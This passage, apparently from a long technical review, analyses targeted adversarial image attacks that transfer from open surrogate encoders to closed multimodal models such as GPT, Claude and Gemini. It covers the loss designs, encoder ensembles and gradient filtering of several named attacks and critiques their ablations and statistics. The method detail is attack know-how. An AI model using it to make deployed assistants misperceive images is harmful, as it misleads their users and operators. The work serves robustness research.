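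The perturbation scales with the picture, so a change of 16 levels becomes 4 in the darkest copy and 64 in the brightest, before the white-balance factors are applied. A pattern that works only at one brightness or colour balance therefore contributes less to the average. Jia and colleagues hope the resulting perturbation will depend less on the surrogates' quirks and survive whatever processing a closed model applies to its input.

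The idea extends the method in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which averaged gradients over copies of an image darkened by successive powers of two, after finding that a network's loss was similar for the original and scaled images. IAU-FOA adds brighter copies and the colour shifts. Its printed formula doesn't clip colour values to the valid range, so a factor of 4 would push any value above 63 past 255. Without clipping, the brightest copies wouldn't look like overexposed photographs, in which bright areas turn plain white.

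This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that colour jitter transferred much worse than cropping. They used colour jitter in place of the crop, whereas IAU-FOA combines its colour changes with spatial processing of the image. Colour changes may be useful alongside cropping even if they are a poor substitute for it.

### Which addition produced the gain

Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on 100 image pairs against six commercial models, with a success threshold of 0.5.

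| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full IAU-FOA | 85.5% |
| Balanced instead of unbalanced transport | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for the encoders | 80.0% |
| No local loss | 69.2% |
| No recoloured copies | 67.5% |

Removing the recoloured copies caused a drop of 18.0 percentage points, about four times the 4.3-point drop from going back to balanced transport. Each test removed one addition and kept the other, so the drops measure what each adds to the full attack, but not what unbalanced transport would add without the copies.

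Some of the 18-point gain may come from using five copies rather than from changing their colours. The version without augmentation presumably computes one gradient per round, and M-Attack-V2's results suggest that averaging several gradients helps by itself. IAU-FOA's algorithm also pairs each copy with its own view of the target, which could add variety. Jia and colleagues compared their method with four other augmentations that also use five copies. The best, Admix, reached 81.8%, which is 3.7 points lower than the brightness and colour changes achieved. Five copies with unaltered colours would have been a useful control.

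In IAU-FOA's ablation, the local loss added 12.0 points with balanced transport and 16.3 with unbalanced transport. These gains are far larger than in FOA-Attack's ablation, but IAU-FOA also gives the loss more weight and uses more clusters and encoders. The version without a local loss drops the patch tokens entirely, and no version keeps them while pairing clusters more simply, such as by nearest neighbour or by weighting all pairs equally (the alternative in the theorem). The 12-point gain therefore measures the value of matching local features, and optimal transport may account for only part of it.

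### Is the gain from unbalanced transport real?

The full attack succeeded in 513 of 600 tests and the balanced version in 487. If all the tests were independent, the difference of 4.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, which would make it barely significant at the 95% level.

The six models' results aren't independent, because all six saw the same 100 perturbed images from each version, and an image that fools one model is more likely to fool the others. For such data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the standard error from whole groups of related results, and comparing two methods item by item when both face the same items. The published averages don't allow this, but they do show that the full attack fooled an average of 0.26 more of the six models per image pair than the balanced one. This gain would be significant only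 if its standard deviation across pairs were below about 1.3 models, and two runs with different random views could easily differ by more than that.

Other tests of the same attack suggest fluctuations of a similar size. The average success rate was 85.5% after 300 rounds, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. It was 79.3% with eight clusters, 85.5% with ten, and between 82.8% and 83.8% with more than ten. These dips and peaks have no obvious cause, so some of the variation is probably random.

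The comparison also favored the full attack. Jia and colleagues chose its settings because they scored best, but did not tune the balanced version in the same way. The ablation seems to reuse the best result from the test that selected ρ, since the success rates match exactly. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the attack's success rate.

The full attack did better than the balanced one on all six models, which is some evidence that unbalanced transport helps. Two rival attacks also trailed IAU-FOA by nearly the same margin on these 100 pairs as on a larger set of 1,000, so the choice of images may add little noise to comparisons. Still, the gain from unbalanced transport doesn't clearly exceed sampling noise, unlike the gains from the local loss and the recoloured copies. The standard error for those two gains would be below six points even if all six models always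 agreed about an image.

A separate comparison on three of the models gives more reason for doubt:

| Local matching | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Balanced transport | 82.3% |
| Unbalanced, same penalty for every cluster | 82.0% |
| Unbalanced, penalty set by confidence | 86.0% |

Unbalanced transport with equal penalties can already put less weight on poor matches, yet it did no better than balanced transport. If forced matches were a major cause of failure, it should have helped. The gain appeared only with the confidence rule, which may change very little. If the clusters' best similarities ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 and averaged 0.7, their penalty weights would range from 0.17 to 0.23, and the solver's exponents from 0.63 to 0.70 instead of staying at 0.67. It would be surprising if such small changes added four points.

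### Keeping only the best patches

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, which also leaves regions unmatched but uses a cruder rule, with no transport calculation. It compares each source patch with the target patch in the same position, keeps the 60% of pairs with the highest similarity and ignores the rest.

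The filter lets the attack skip the places where the two layouts fit worst. Like IAU-FOA's penalties, it favours content that the source already resembles. Removing this part of PRAF-Attack lowered its average success rate on five models from 81.4% to 76.2%. That test also used only 100 image pairs, so the 5.2-point difference calls for the same caution.

The rule is much faster to compute than FOA-Attack's transport. In the same paper's timing test, PRAF-Attack took 109 seconds per image, compared with 105 for M-Attack and 245 for FOA-Attack. This speed makes it practical to match patches at several depths of an encoder, and PRAF-Attack applies the filter to features from inner layers.

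## Other features to match: inner layers, attention values and frequency bands

Besides PRAF-Attack, several recent attacks change which features they compare. SGHA-Attack matches feature summaries from several layers, V-Attack edits the value vectors in attention, and FRA-Attack splits the patch tokens into frequency bands before matching them. Each paper attributes its gain to a property of the chosen feature. But the ablations mostly fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that extra constraints and smoother gradients keep the perturbation from overfitting to one surrogate model.

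### Untargeted forerunners from 2024

The idea of attacking inner layers is older than the targeted attacks that use it. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, pushed every token of a picture away from its own clean value, in every layer of a CLIP encoder. If f_lp is token p in layer l, the attack solves:

minimise over δ:  Σ_l Σ_p cos( f_lp(x + δ), f_lp(x) ),  subject to the usual budget.

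On ViT-B/16, this adds up 2,364 similarities, one for each of the 197 tokens in each of the 12 layers. Hu and colleagues call the method patch representation misalignment. They reason that an attacker who doesn't know what the victim model will be used for can't know which regions matter, and so should damage them all.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because the attack targeted open models from 2023 and aimed only to make them fail. At a perturbation budget of 8, it reduced LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.1% to 37.6%. An earlier attack's loss, based on Euclidean distance between features, reduced it only to 52.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that attacking all layers worked better than attacking only the last layer or a single middle one, and that computing cosine similarity separately for each token worked better than computing it once over all the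 features concatenated.

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang et al., 2024) attacks only the output tokens, but with three losses. The first pushes each token away from its clean value. The second pushes it away from the centre of its cluster in the clean picture, so that tokens from the same object become less alike. The third pushes the class token away from the picture's caption. With squared distance and equal weights, the first two losses are equivalent to pushing each token away from the midpoint between its clean value and its cluster centre. The attack needs the victim's own image encoder, so it isn't a transfer attack in the sense used here.

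Neither attack needs a rule for matching patches, because each token is compared with its own value in the clean image. A targeted attack between two unrelated photographs has no such pairing, so patches have to be matched some other way, and again for every extra layer the attack uses.

### Matching at several depths

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, avoid the pairing problem by averaging the patches. Their attack starts from a caption instead of a target image. A text-to-image generator makes a pool of pictures from the caption, and the attack keeps the five "anchors" whose CLIP features are closest to it. The loss uses cosine distance and has four parts:

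- Text: the distance from the perturbed image's global feature to the caption's feature.
- Anchors: the average distance from that global feature to those of the five anchors.
- Layers: at layers 7, 9 and 11 of ViT-B/32, the distance from the class token to the anchors' average class token, plus 0.7 times the distance from the average patch token to the anchors' average patch token.
- Inner text: at the same layers, the distance from the class token to a token at the corresponding depth of the text encoder, after CLIP's final linear maps have brought both into the shared space.

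The stated reason for using three layers and more than one reference picture is that matching only the last layer and a single picture overfits to the surrogate. A perturbation that has to produce the right features at three depths can't rely on a quirk of the final layer.

Some parts of the attack do less than their descriptions suggest. The anchors' weights are supposed to emphasise the most relevant pictures, but the attack divides each similarity by 5 before exponentiating it, so two anchors whose similarities to the caption differ by 0.05 get weights that differ by only 1%. Even the largest possible difference would give a ratio of only 1.5. In practice the anchors are blended almost equally, much like the auxiliary pictures in M-Attack-V2. The "spatial" part of the layer loss averages over all patches, which discards their positions and makes it another global feature. The inner text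 loss applies CLIP's final maps to layer 7, but training applied them only to the last layer's output, so they may not produce meaningful features from layer 7.

The ablation used 1,000 images, a budget of 8 and a judge model that decided whether the answer matched the target. These are the targeted success rates:

| Loss | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
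| Text + anchors | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Text + layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Text + inner text | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Text + anchors + layers | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| All four | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The layer loss has the largest effect on all three models. When the attack already uses the layer loss and the anchors, adding the inner text loss changes the result by at most one point in either direction. In a separate test on UniDiffuser, layers spread over the upper half of the network did better than any single layer or the last few layers.

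These differences are far too large to be chance, but they may not measure transfer, because each surrogate appears to have been the same size as the victim's encoder and may have been that encoder. The three victims contain a ViT-B/32, a ViT-G/14 and a ViT-L/14. SGHA-Attack has settings for surrogates of exactly those sizes, and the layer tests apply those settings to the same victims.

The baselines show the same pattern. AttackVLM's image-to-image variant, which barely changed LLaVA's answers in its original test, succeeded on 61.0% of images here, compared with 11.1% for M-Attack. On GPT-4o, at a budget of 16, AttackVLM succeeded on 0% and M-Attack on 47%. Random crops reduce overfitting to the surrogate, which helps when the victim uses a different encoder but hurts when it uses the same one.

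Adding SGHA-Attack's losses to M-Attack's framework raised the rate on GPT-4o from 47% to 79% on 100 pairs. This is good evidence that at least one of the added components transfers. But Wang and colleagues removed components one at a time only on the open models, so most of the gain on GPT-4o could come from the anchors.

### Value vectors and single objects

In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue the narrower goal of making a model mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat, without changing how it interprets the rest of the scene. This requires locating the dog, and they argue that patch tokens are a poor guide because self-attention has mixed information from the whole scene into each one.

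They use value vectors instead. In self-attention, each token has a value vector computed from that token alone, and the layer's output for any token is a weighted average of all the value vectors. V-Attack takes the values from the last layer, before that layer averages them. In each round it crops the picture at random, as M-Attack does, and then:

1. It runs the value vectors through one more self-attention step, in which they also decide the weights. Patches with similar values reinforce each other.
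2. It maps each resulting vector into CLIP's shared space and computes its similarity sᵢ to the source word, "dog".
3. It selects the patches whose similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If the similarities run from 0.10 to 0.28, the threshold is 0.19.
4. It changes the pixels to raise the sum, over the selected patches, of sᵢ(cat) − sᵢ(dog).

The attack reselects patches in every round, dropping those that no longer resemble a dog and moving on to those that still do. But at least one patch is always above the midpoint, so if a crop leaves out the dog, the attack edits whichever patches most resemble a dog.

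Nie and colleagues support the choice of value vectors with measurements on clean images. In one picture, the highest similarity to "dog" was 0.28 for value vectors and 0.22 for patch tokens, and the highest similarity to "horse" was 0.33 against 0.25. The similarity maps for value vectors also followed the animals' outlines more closely. A few channels with very high activations dominate the patch tokens, while activations in the value vectors are more even across channels. The channels that dominate the patch tokens also stand out in the class token, which suggests that they encode the scene as a whole.

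The other measurement in *V-Attack* is less convincing. The paper reports that the entropy of values stays high through all the layers, while the entropy of patch tokens drops in the middle layers, and takes this as a sign that values contain richer local information. But the entropy formula in its supplement measures how evenly activations are spread, so a feature map with the same number everywhere would have the highest possible entropy and contain no information.

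Values in the last layer also contain more information from other tokens than the argument implies. The encoder in these tests has 24 layers, so each token has been through 23 rounds of mixing before the last layer computes its value. V-Attack skips only the final round, and then adds its own mixing step.

Better localisation on clean pictures doesn't establish better transfer. Testing that would require running the same attack on patch tokens and on values, with the same crops, surrogates and text guidance. A test in the supplement to *V-Attack* suggests that the choice of layers also matters. With one surrogate, attacking the values of the last four layers instead of only the last raised the captioning score from 0.283 to 0.465 on InternVL, an open model, and from 0.445 to 0.472 on GPT-4o. *V-Attack* attributes this to the disentangled nature of values, but Hu and colleagues also gained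 from using more layers when attacking ordinary tokens.

Cropping matters less in V-Attack than in M-Attack. With crops that cover at least 90% of the picture, V-Attack scored 0.423 on LLaVA's captions, compared with 0.504 for crops of at least 75% and 0.529 for at least 50%. M-Attack nearly always failed without its crops. But even the largest crops shift the patch grid, so these results don't show that V-Attack would work without cropping.

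An answer scores 1 if it names the target object and not the original, 0 if it names only the original, and 0.5 otherwise, so the reported scores are not success rates. An attack that always made the dog unrecognisable but never produced a cat would score 0.5. V-Attack's 0.504 on LLaVA, against 0.370 for M-Attack, could therefore reflect many different mixtures of real substitutions and vague answers. LLaVA uses the same encoder as one of the surrogates.

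### High frequencies in the tokens, low ones in the gradient

FRA-Attack returns to whole target images and optimal transport, but changes which features the transport matches. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* argues that FOA-Attack's cluster centres mostly repeat what the global feature contains, because they are averages.

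The proposed remedy is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of cosine waves. Slow waves capture gradual changes along the sequence and fast waves capture abrupt ones. For P patch tokens e₀ to e_{P−1}, the component at frequency k is:

F_k = Σₙ eₙ · cos( π(n + ½)k / P ).

The zero-frequency component, F₀, is the average token multiplied by the number of tokens, P. The attack drops the ten lowest frequencies, keeps the ten largest components among the rest, and matches them to the target's using Sinkhorn transport. It adds this loss to the usual global loss with a weight of 0.2.

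The filter removes the average, but the "high frequencies" it keeps include some coarse layout, because the transform runs along the tokens in a single line, row after row. On ViT-B/16's 14 by 14 grid, a smooth change from the left of the picture to the right repeats every 14 tokens, which puts it around k = 28, far above the cutoff. The filter therefore keeps this change but drops the same change from top to bottom, which falls below the cutoff.

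The components also depend on position, whereas clustering does not. If the target's dog moves seven patches to the side, the component at k = 28 changes sign, so one that matched it perfectly is now its exact opposite.

An appendix to the FRA-Attack paper claims that the components contain more independent information than cluster centres because the cosine waves are orthogonal. However, orthogonal waves don't guarantee independent components. If a picture's patches have only two distinct feature vectors, one for dog and one for background, every component above k = 0 is a multiple of the difference between those two vectors.

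The cutoff tests don't show whether high frequencies matter. Dropping the lowest 5, 10, 15 or 20 frequencies gave average success rates between 60.0% and 60.7%. The paper takes this stability as a sign that the two bands are well separated. It could equally mean that the cutoff has very little effect, since ten frequencies are only 5% of those on ViT-B/16. Matching the low band instead, or using no cutoff, would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports neither test.

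The other half of FRA-Attack applies a cosine transform to the gradient with respect to the pixels, this time in two dimensions. It multiplies each frequency by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A frequency halfway up the scale keeps 35% of its amplitude, and one at nine tenths keeps 3%. This blurs the gradient, so neighbouring pixels more often move in the same direction. The stated reason for damping high frequencies is that a surrogate's quirks show up mainly there. That fits the earlier finding that gradients change sharply when the patch grid shifts by a few pixels.

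The ablation covers 1,000 pairs, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| No gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| No frequency matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% | 53.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% | 36.5% |

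Removing either the frequency matching or the gradient filter lowers the average by a few points, though on Gemini the attack did better without the filter. According to the appendix, the switch from clusters to frequencies explains the rise from FOA-Attack's 36.5% to the 54.9% reached without the filter. That is hard to believe when removing the frequency matching altogether lowers the result by only 3.8 points, unless the gradient filter makes up for most of the loss. No version removes both, so the table doesn't show how well the rest of the attack would do alone.

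Momentum seems to account for much of the success. In a test on 100 pairs, the average success rate was 60.0% with momentum and 38.0% without it. FRA-Attack's version does not reduce the weight of old gradients, so each step follows the sum of all gradients so far, each scaled to the same total size.

The evidence for the filter is better than the evidence for frequency matching, if only because several different filters helped. On six models and 100 pairs, the average rate was 62.8% with no filter, 69.0% with the chosen filter, and 65.7% and 66.8% with two other smooth filters. But the rate is sensitive to the filter's exponent. It was 60.5% at an exponent of 0.5, lower than with no filter, and 57.0% at 2.5. A very mild blur shouldn't do worse than both no blur and a moderate one, so some of this pattern is probably noise, and the 69.0% is the best of several tries.

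### One cause or several

If these additions all help by reducing overfitting to the surrogate, each should help less when another is already present. SGHA-Attack's ablation allows a rough check. On UniDiffuser, the anchors alone multiplied the odds of success by about 5 and the layer loss alone by about 6. If the two effects were independent, using both should have raised the success rate to about 97%, but it reached only 88.8%, which suggests a good deal of overlap. On BLIP-2, the same calculation gives 96.1% and the attack reached 95.7%, so the two seem to work separately there. Neither result is a firm guide to closed models, because the surrogates may match the victims' encoders.

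The most consistent finding is that using more layers helps. It did when Hu and colleagues pushed tokens away from their clean values, when SGHA-Attack pulled averages towards anchors, and when V-Attack moved attention values towards a word. These features and goals differ so much that the benefit probably comes from constraining several layers at once, not from any one feature. The blurred gradient and momentum don't involve the choice of feature. A general reduction in overfitting could explain why all of these help, but V-Attack selects patches for a different purpose, to control which object changes.

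None of the three papers tests its attack against either of the others: V-Attack came first, SGHA-Attack's comparisons omit it, and FRA-Attack's omit both. All three include M-Attack as a baseline, but their gains still aren't directly comparable because *SGHA-Attack* starts from captions, *V-Attack* gives half marks for vague answers, and the FRA-Attack paper uses newer victim models and a similarity threshold. A useful experiment would keep the crops, surrogates, optimiser and number of rounds fixed, and test layer matching and the gradient filter separately and together on the same closed models. If either added little once the other was in place, that would be much stronger evidence that their gains share a cause than any of the current ablations.

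## Choosing and weighting the surrogate encoders

Every loss described so far is computed on a set of surrogate encoders, and changing the set can alter the result more than changing the loss. In one test, replacing two encoders that use 16-pixel patches with two that use 32-pixel patches raised an attack's success rate on Claude 3.7 from 16% to 70%, but lowered it on GPT-4o and Gemini. An attacker who can't look inside the victim model therefore has a reason to use several kinds of encoder at once. For ensembles that already do this, the newest tests suggest that the attack method matters more than further changes to the encoders.

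### Why one encoder is not enough

M-Attack averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-g/14, which was trained on LAION-2B. Li and colleagues expect different vision models to share some features, and a perturbation that works on several encoders is more likely to rely on those shared features.

The variance formula for averaging over crops also applies to averaging over encoders. If the quirks of any two encoders have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three encoders leaves 67% of the quirks' variance, and averaging five leaves 60%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three leaves only 47%. Adding encoders is therefore less useful than finding ones with different quirks. Open CLIP models probably have many quirks in common, because they share a training objective and LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to help select the data for the LAION versions.

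Li and colleagues report that using a single encoder instead of three lowered M-Attack's KMR and ASR by about 40%. If that applies to the 95% on GPT-4o, one encoder would reach 55% or 57%, depending on whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. Whole-image matching with all three encoders reached 5%. Cropping therefore helped M-Attack more than the ensemble did, although combining them helped more than the sum of their separate gains.

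Using an ensemble doesn't make every attack effective. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tests SGHA-Attack's losses on six commercial models, using the target image itself instead of the generated anchors. The attack succeeded on at most 2% of images with one CLIP encoder and on 1% to 4% with three.

### Patch width as a second scale

Random crops already vary how much of the original picture each patch covers. Encoders with different patch widths extend that range. For square crops covering between 50% and 100% of a 224-pixel image, the widths are:

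| Encoder's patch width | Patches per input | Width covered in the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 256 | 9.9 to 14 pixels |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 11.3 to 16 pixels |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 22.6 to 32 pixels |

The first two ranges mostly overlap, while the third is separate. Enlarging a crop only makes each patch cover less of the picture, so no crop can make a 16-pixel encoder work at the scale of a 32-pixel one. ViT-B/32 is therefore almost the only source of the coarser scale in M-Attack's ensemble.

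Li and colleagues argue that encoders with small patches add fine detail to the perturbation and those with large patches preserve its overall structure. They support this with images of the perturbations, amplified five times and sharpened, in which the difference is visible. They describe it as a difference in "perception fields", but self-attention gives every token access to the whole image at any patch size. Patch size changes how finely the encoder divides the image before self-attention begins.

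Different patch widths may also reduce overfitting because the encoders' patch grids don't line up, regardless of the level of detail or structure each encoder responds to. Inside a 224-pixel input, the boundaries of a 14-pixel grid and a 32-pixel grid never coincide, and those of 14-pixel and 16-pixel grids coincide only in the middle. A pattern that exploits its alignment with one encoder's grid is therefore misaligned with another's.

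### The best encoder depends on the victim

Jia and colleagues tested whole-image matching with each of M-Attack's three encoders separately, alongside M-Attack itself. These are the success rates on 1,000 image pairs at a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ViT-B/16 | 16.2% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
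| Whole image, ViT-B/32 | 5.3% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Whole image, ViT-g/14 | 39.7% | 42.4% | 28.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| M-Attack, all three | 60.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 6.0% | 8.9% |

The LAION-trained ViT-g/14 did best by a wide margin on the GPT and Gemini models, and ViT-B/32 did best on both Claude models. On Claude 3.5, ViT-B/32 succeeded on 48 images and ViT-g/14 on three, a gap far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues measured a much lower rate for the same baseline on GPT-4o, so comparisons within this table are more reliable than the absolute values.

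An attack using only ViT-B/32, with no cropping, came within 1.2 and 1.6 points of M-Attack on the two Claude models. With 1,000 images, gaps that small could be due to chance. On these models, choosing the right encoder seems to have mattered about as much as everything else in M-Attack.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern by removing one encoder at a time from M-Attack, on 100 images and at a threshold of 0.3:

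| Encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

They conclude that Claude responds to consistent overall structure, while GPT-4o and Gemini respond to detail. But ViT-g/14 differs from the other encoders in size and training data as well as patch width, so small patches may not be why it matters for GPT-4o and Gemini. They also tried BLIP-2's encoder in place of another CLIP encoder, which improved the results on GPT-4o and Gemini but worsened them on Claude 3.5.

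A later test in *Pushing the Frontier* comes much closer to isolating patch width. It compares pairs of encoders that share a patch width:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP ViT-B/32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

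The first two pairs each combine one encoder from OpenAI with one trained on LAION-2B, and all four encoders are Base size. The pairs differ mainly in patch width, which changed the result by 54 points on Claude 3.7 and by 32 points in the opposite direction on Gemini.

DINOv2, in the last row, is a vision transformer trained on images without captions. Perturbations computed with it, and without any CLIP encoder, succeed on GPT-4o 91% of the time. The success of earlier attacks with CLIP surrogates is therefore poor evidence that the victim model contains something like CLIP.

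Transfer among the open encoders hints at why Claude 3.7 stood out. The M-Attack-V2 team made perturbations on one encoder at a time and measured how similar the perturbed and target images became on the others, over 1,000 images. Similarities on different encoders aren't directly comparable, so the useful comparison is between surrogates for the same victim:

| Surrogate | Similarity on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 | Similarity on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 |
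|---|---|---|
| LAION-trained ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| LAION-trained ViT-B/32 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Perturbations from the 32-pixel encoder worked almost as well on ViT-B/16 as those from another 16-pixel encoder, but perturbations from the 16-pixel encoder did much worse on ViT-B/32. Perhaps an encoder with smaller patches can still recognise coarse patterns, while fine patterns partly cancel out inside a large patch. Claude 3.7 behaved like the 32-pixel encoder in this table. It may have used coarse patches, but resizing the picture before encoding might have a similar effect, and no outside test of this kind can distinguish the two.

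These preferences don't seem to be permanent traits of a company's models. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, M-Attack reached 95% on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5. In the October 2026 tests in *Pushing the Frontier*, it reached 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### How M-Attack-V2 chose its ensemble

M-Attack-V2 started from a pool of CLIP, DINOv2 and BLIP-2 encoders. It excluded BLIP-2 and the largest DINOv2 for poor transfer, then compared the same-width pairs above. It kept the two ViT-B/32 encoders and tried adding one encoder with 14-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches. The final set, called PE+ (patch ensemble plus), adds OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and a LAION-trained ViT-G/14 to these two. The table of transfer between encoders doesn't include a ViT-G/14, so it doesn't explain the choice of that encoder.

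PE+ reached 99% on GPT-4o, 67% on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best pair, which was different for each victim, reached 96%, 70% and 92% respectively. The clearest benefit of mixing patch widths is that one ensemble matched or nearly matched the specialised pair on every victim.

The choice of encoders within the set made less difference. Five other sets of four encoders, all including at least one ViT-B/32, scored 97% to 99% on GPT-4o, 59% to 73% on Claude 3.7 and 90% to 96% on Gemini. PE+ was not the best set on Claude, but it scored highest on the strictest keyword measure, with GPT-4o's captions containing every target keyword for 40% of images, compared with at most 28% for the other sets.

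The team presents the final set of encoders as the most balanced across the three commercial models. The team needed those models' answers to choose it that way, so its scores on them are probably somewhat inflated. The later results on GPT-6 and other new models are a better test because the team had already chosen the encoders using older models.

The paper also reports that the selected encoders concentrate their attention on the main object, while the discarded ones spread it over separate regions. The attention maps illustrate this difference but don't establish that it causes better transfer.

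### Two rules for weighting the encoders

M-Attack gives every encoder the same weight. Jia and colleagues worried that the attack would then favour encoders that are easy to match and neglect the rest. In each round, FOA-Attack computes the ratio of each encoder's current loss to its loss one round earlier, and converts the ratios into weights:

sᵢ = Lᵢ(now) / Lᵢ(one round earlier),

wᵢ = m · exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

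A loss that falls quickly has a small ratio and so receives a small weight. The paper calls sᵢ the "learning speed", although it is lower when learning is faster. The formula still produces the intended weighting. The factor m keeps the average weight at 1.

IAU-FOA applies the same conversion to a similarity score instead of a loss. Jia and colleagues define this score as the global similarity plus twice the transported local similarity. An encoder with a larger relative gain in the score gets a larger weight.

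Suppose three encoders all start at a similarity of 0.20, which is a loss of 0.80. Leaving out the local term for simplicity, the two rules give:

| Encoder | Similarity | Loss | FOA-Attack weight | IAU-FOA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| B | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.81 |

FOA-Attack shifts weight towards encoder C, which made no progress, and IAU-FOA shifts it towards A, which made the most. But if one encoder's similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and another's from 0.60 to 0.70, both rules give more weight to the first. Because its similarity started low and its loss high, its small gain is a large relative increase in similarity, which IAU-FOA favours, and a small relative drop in loss, which FOA-Attack favours.

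The example exaggerates how far FOA-Attack's weights move. If an encoder's loss falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.30 over 300 rounds, it drops by about 0.3% per round, and the encoder's weight would be only 0.3% lower than that of an encoder that made no progress. For one encoder to get twice the weight of another, their loss ratios would have to differ by 0.69 in a single round. Random crops probably change the loss much more from round to round than steady progress does, so the weights mostly reflect how the latest crop changed each encoder's loss.

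IAU-FOA's ratios can vary more, also for reasons that have little to do with progress. The attack updates the weights for each of its five recoloured copies, so it often compares scores from copies of different brightness within the same round. An encoder whose score rises from 0.2 on a very dark copy to 0.3 on a lighter one gets a ratio of 1.5 even though the perturbation hasn't changed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the copies can affect the ratio. The ratio is also unstable when scores are near zero, where an increase from 0.02 to 0.04 gives a ratio of 2.

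In the ablations, weighting the surrogate encoders equally lowered FOA-Attack's score by two points on GPT-4o and three on Claude 3.5, and lowered IAU-FOA's by 5.5 points on average. Even the 5.5-point drop is about the size of the gain from unbalanced transport, which didn't clearly exceed the noise.

If two nearly opposite rules both help, the stated reason for at least one of them is doubtful. The FOA-Attack result is small enough to be chance. In IAU-FOA, weights that change sharply from copy to copy might act as another random augmentation by keeping the perturbation from fitting one fixed combination of encoders. Neither paper tests this by using randomly drawn weights with the same spread.

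### MPCAttack's mixture of training methods

All the encoders in PE+ are CLIP models, whereas MPCAttack, a 2026 attack from another group, combines encoders trained in different ways. According to *Pushing the Frontier*, it uses three CLIP encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and a LAION-trained ViT-G/14), DINOv2-B, and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model. In the IAU-FOA paper, Jia and colleagues say MPCAttack is meant to reduce the bias of the surrogates' representations, and IAU-FOA adopts the same kinds of surrogate.

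The argument for this mixture is that its encoders' quirks should be less correlated. Models trained to match captions may share quirks that a model trained only on images lacks. InternVL3 adds features from a system that, like the victim models, connects vision to a language model.

The M-Attack-V2 team ran MPCAttack's official code and then ran their own attack on three different sets of surrogates, including MPCAttack's. These are the success rates on OpenAI's models, with 100 image pairs and a threshold of 0.3:

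| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | Its own five | 48% | 38% | 49% |
| M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack's five | 74% | 62% | 81% |
| M-Attack-V2 | PE+ | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| M-Attack-V2 | PE+, DINOv2-B and InternVL3-1B | 73% | 75% | 83% |

On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all four versions scored at least 95%, which leaves no room to distinguish them.

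Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3 to PE+ gained 13, 14 and 7 points on the three OpenAI models. Earlier repetitions of M-Attack-V2 varied by up to 18 points on Luna and 9 on Astra, so none of these gains is reliable by itself, though all three models showed one. The test added both encoders at once, so it doesn't show whether the image-only training of DINOv2 or the multimodal training of InternVL3 helped.

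### Better encoders or better matching

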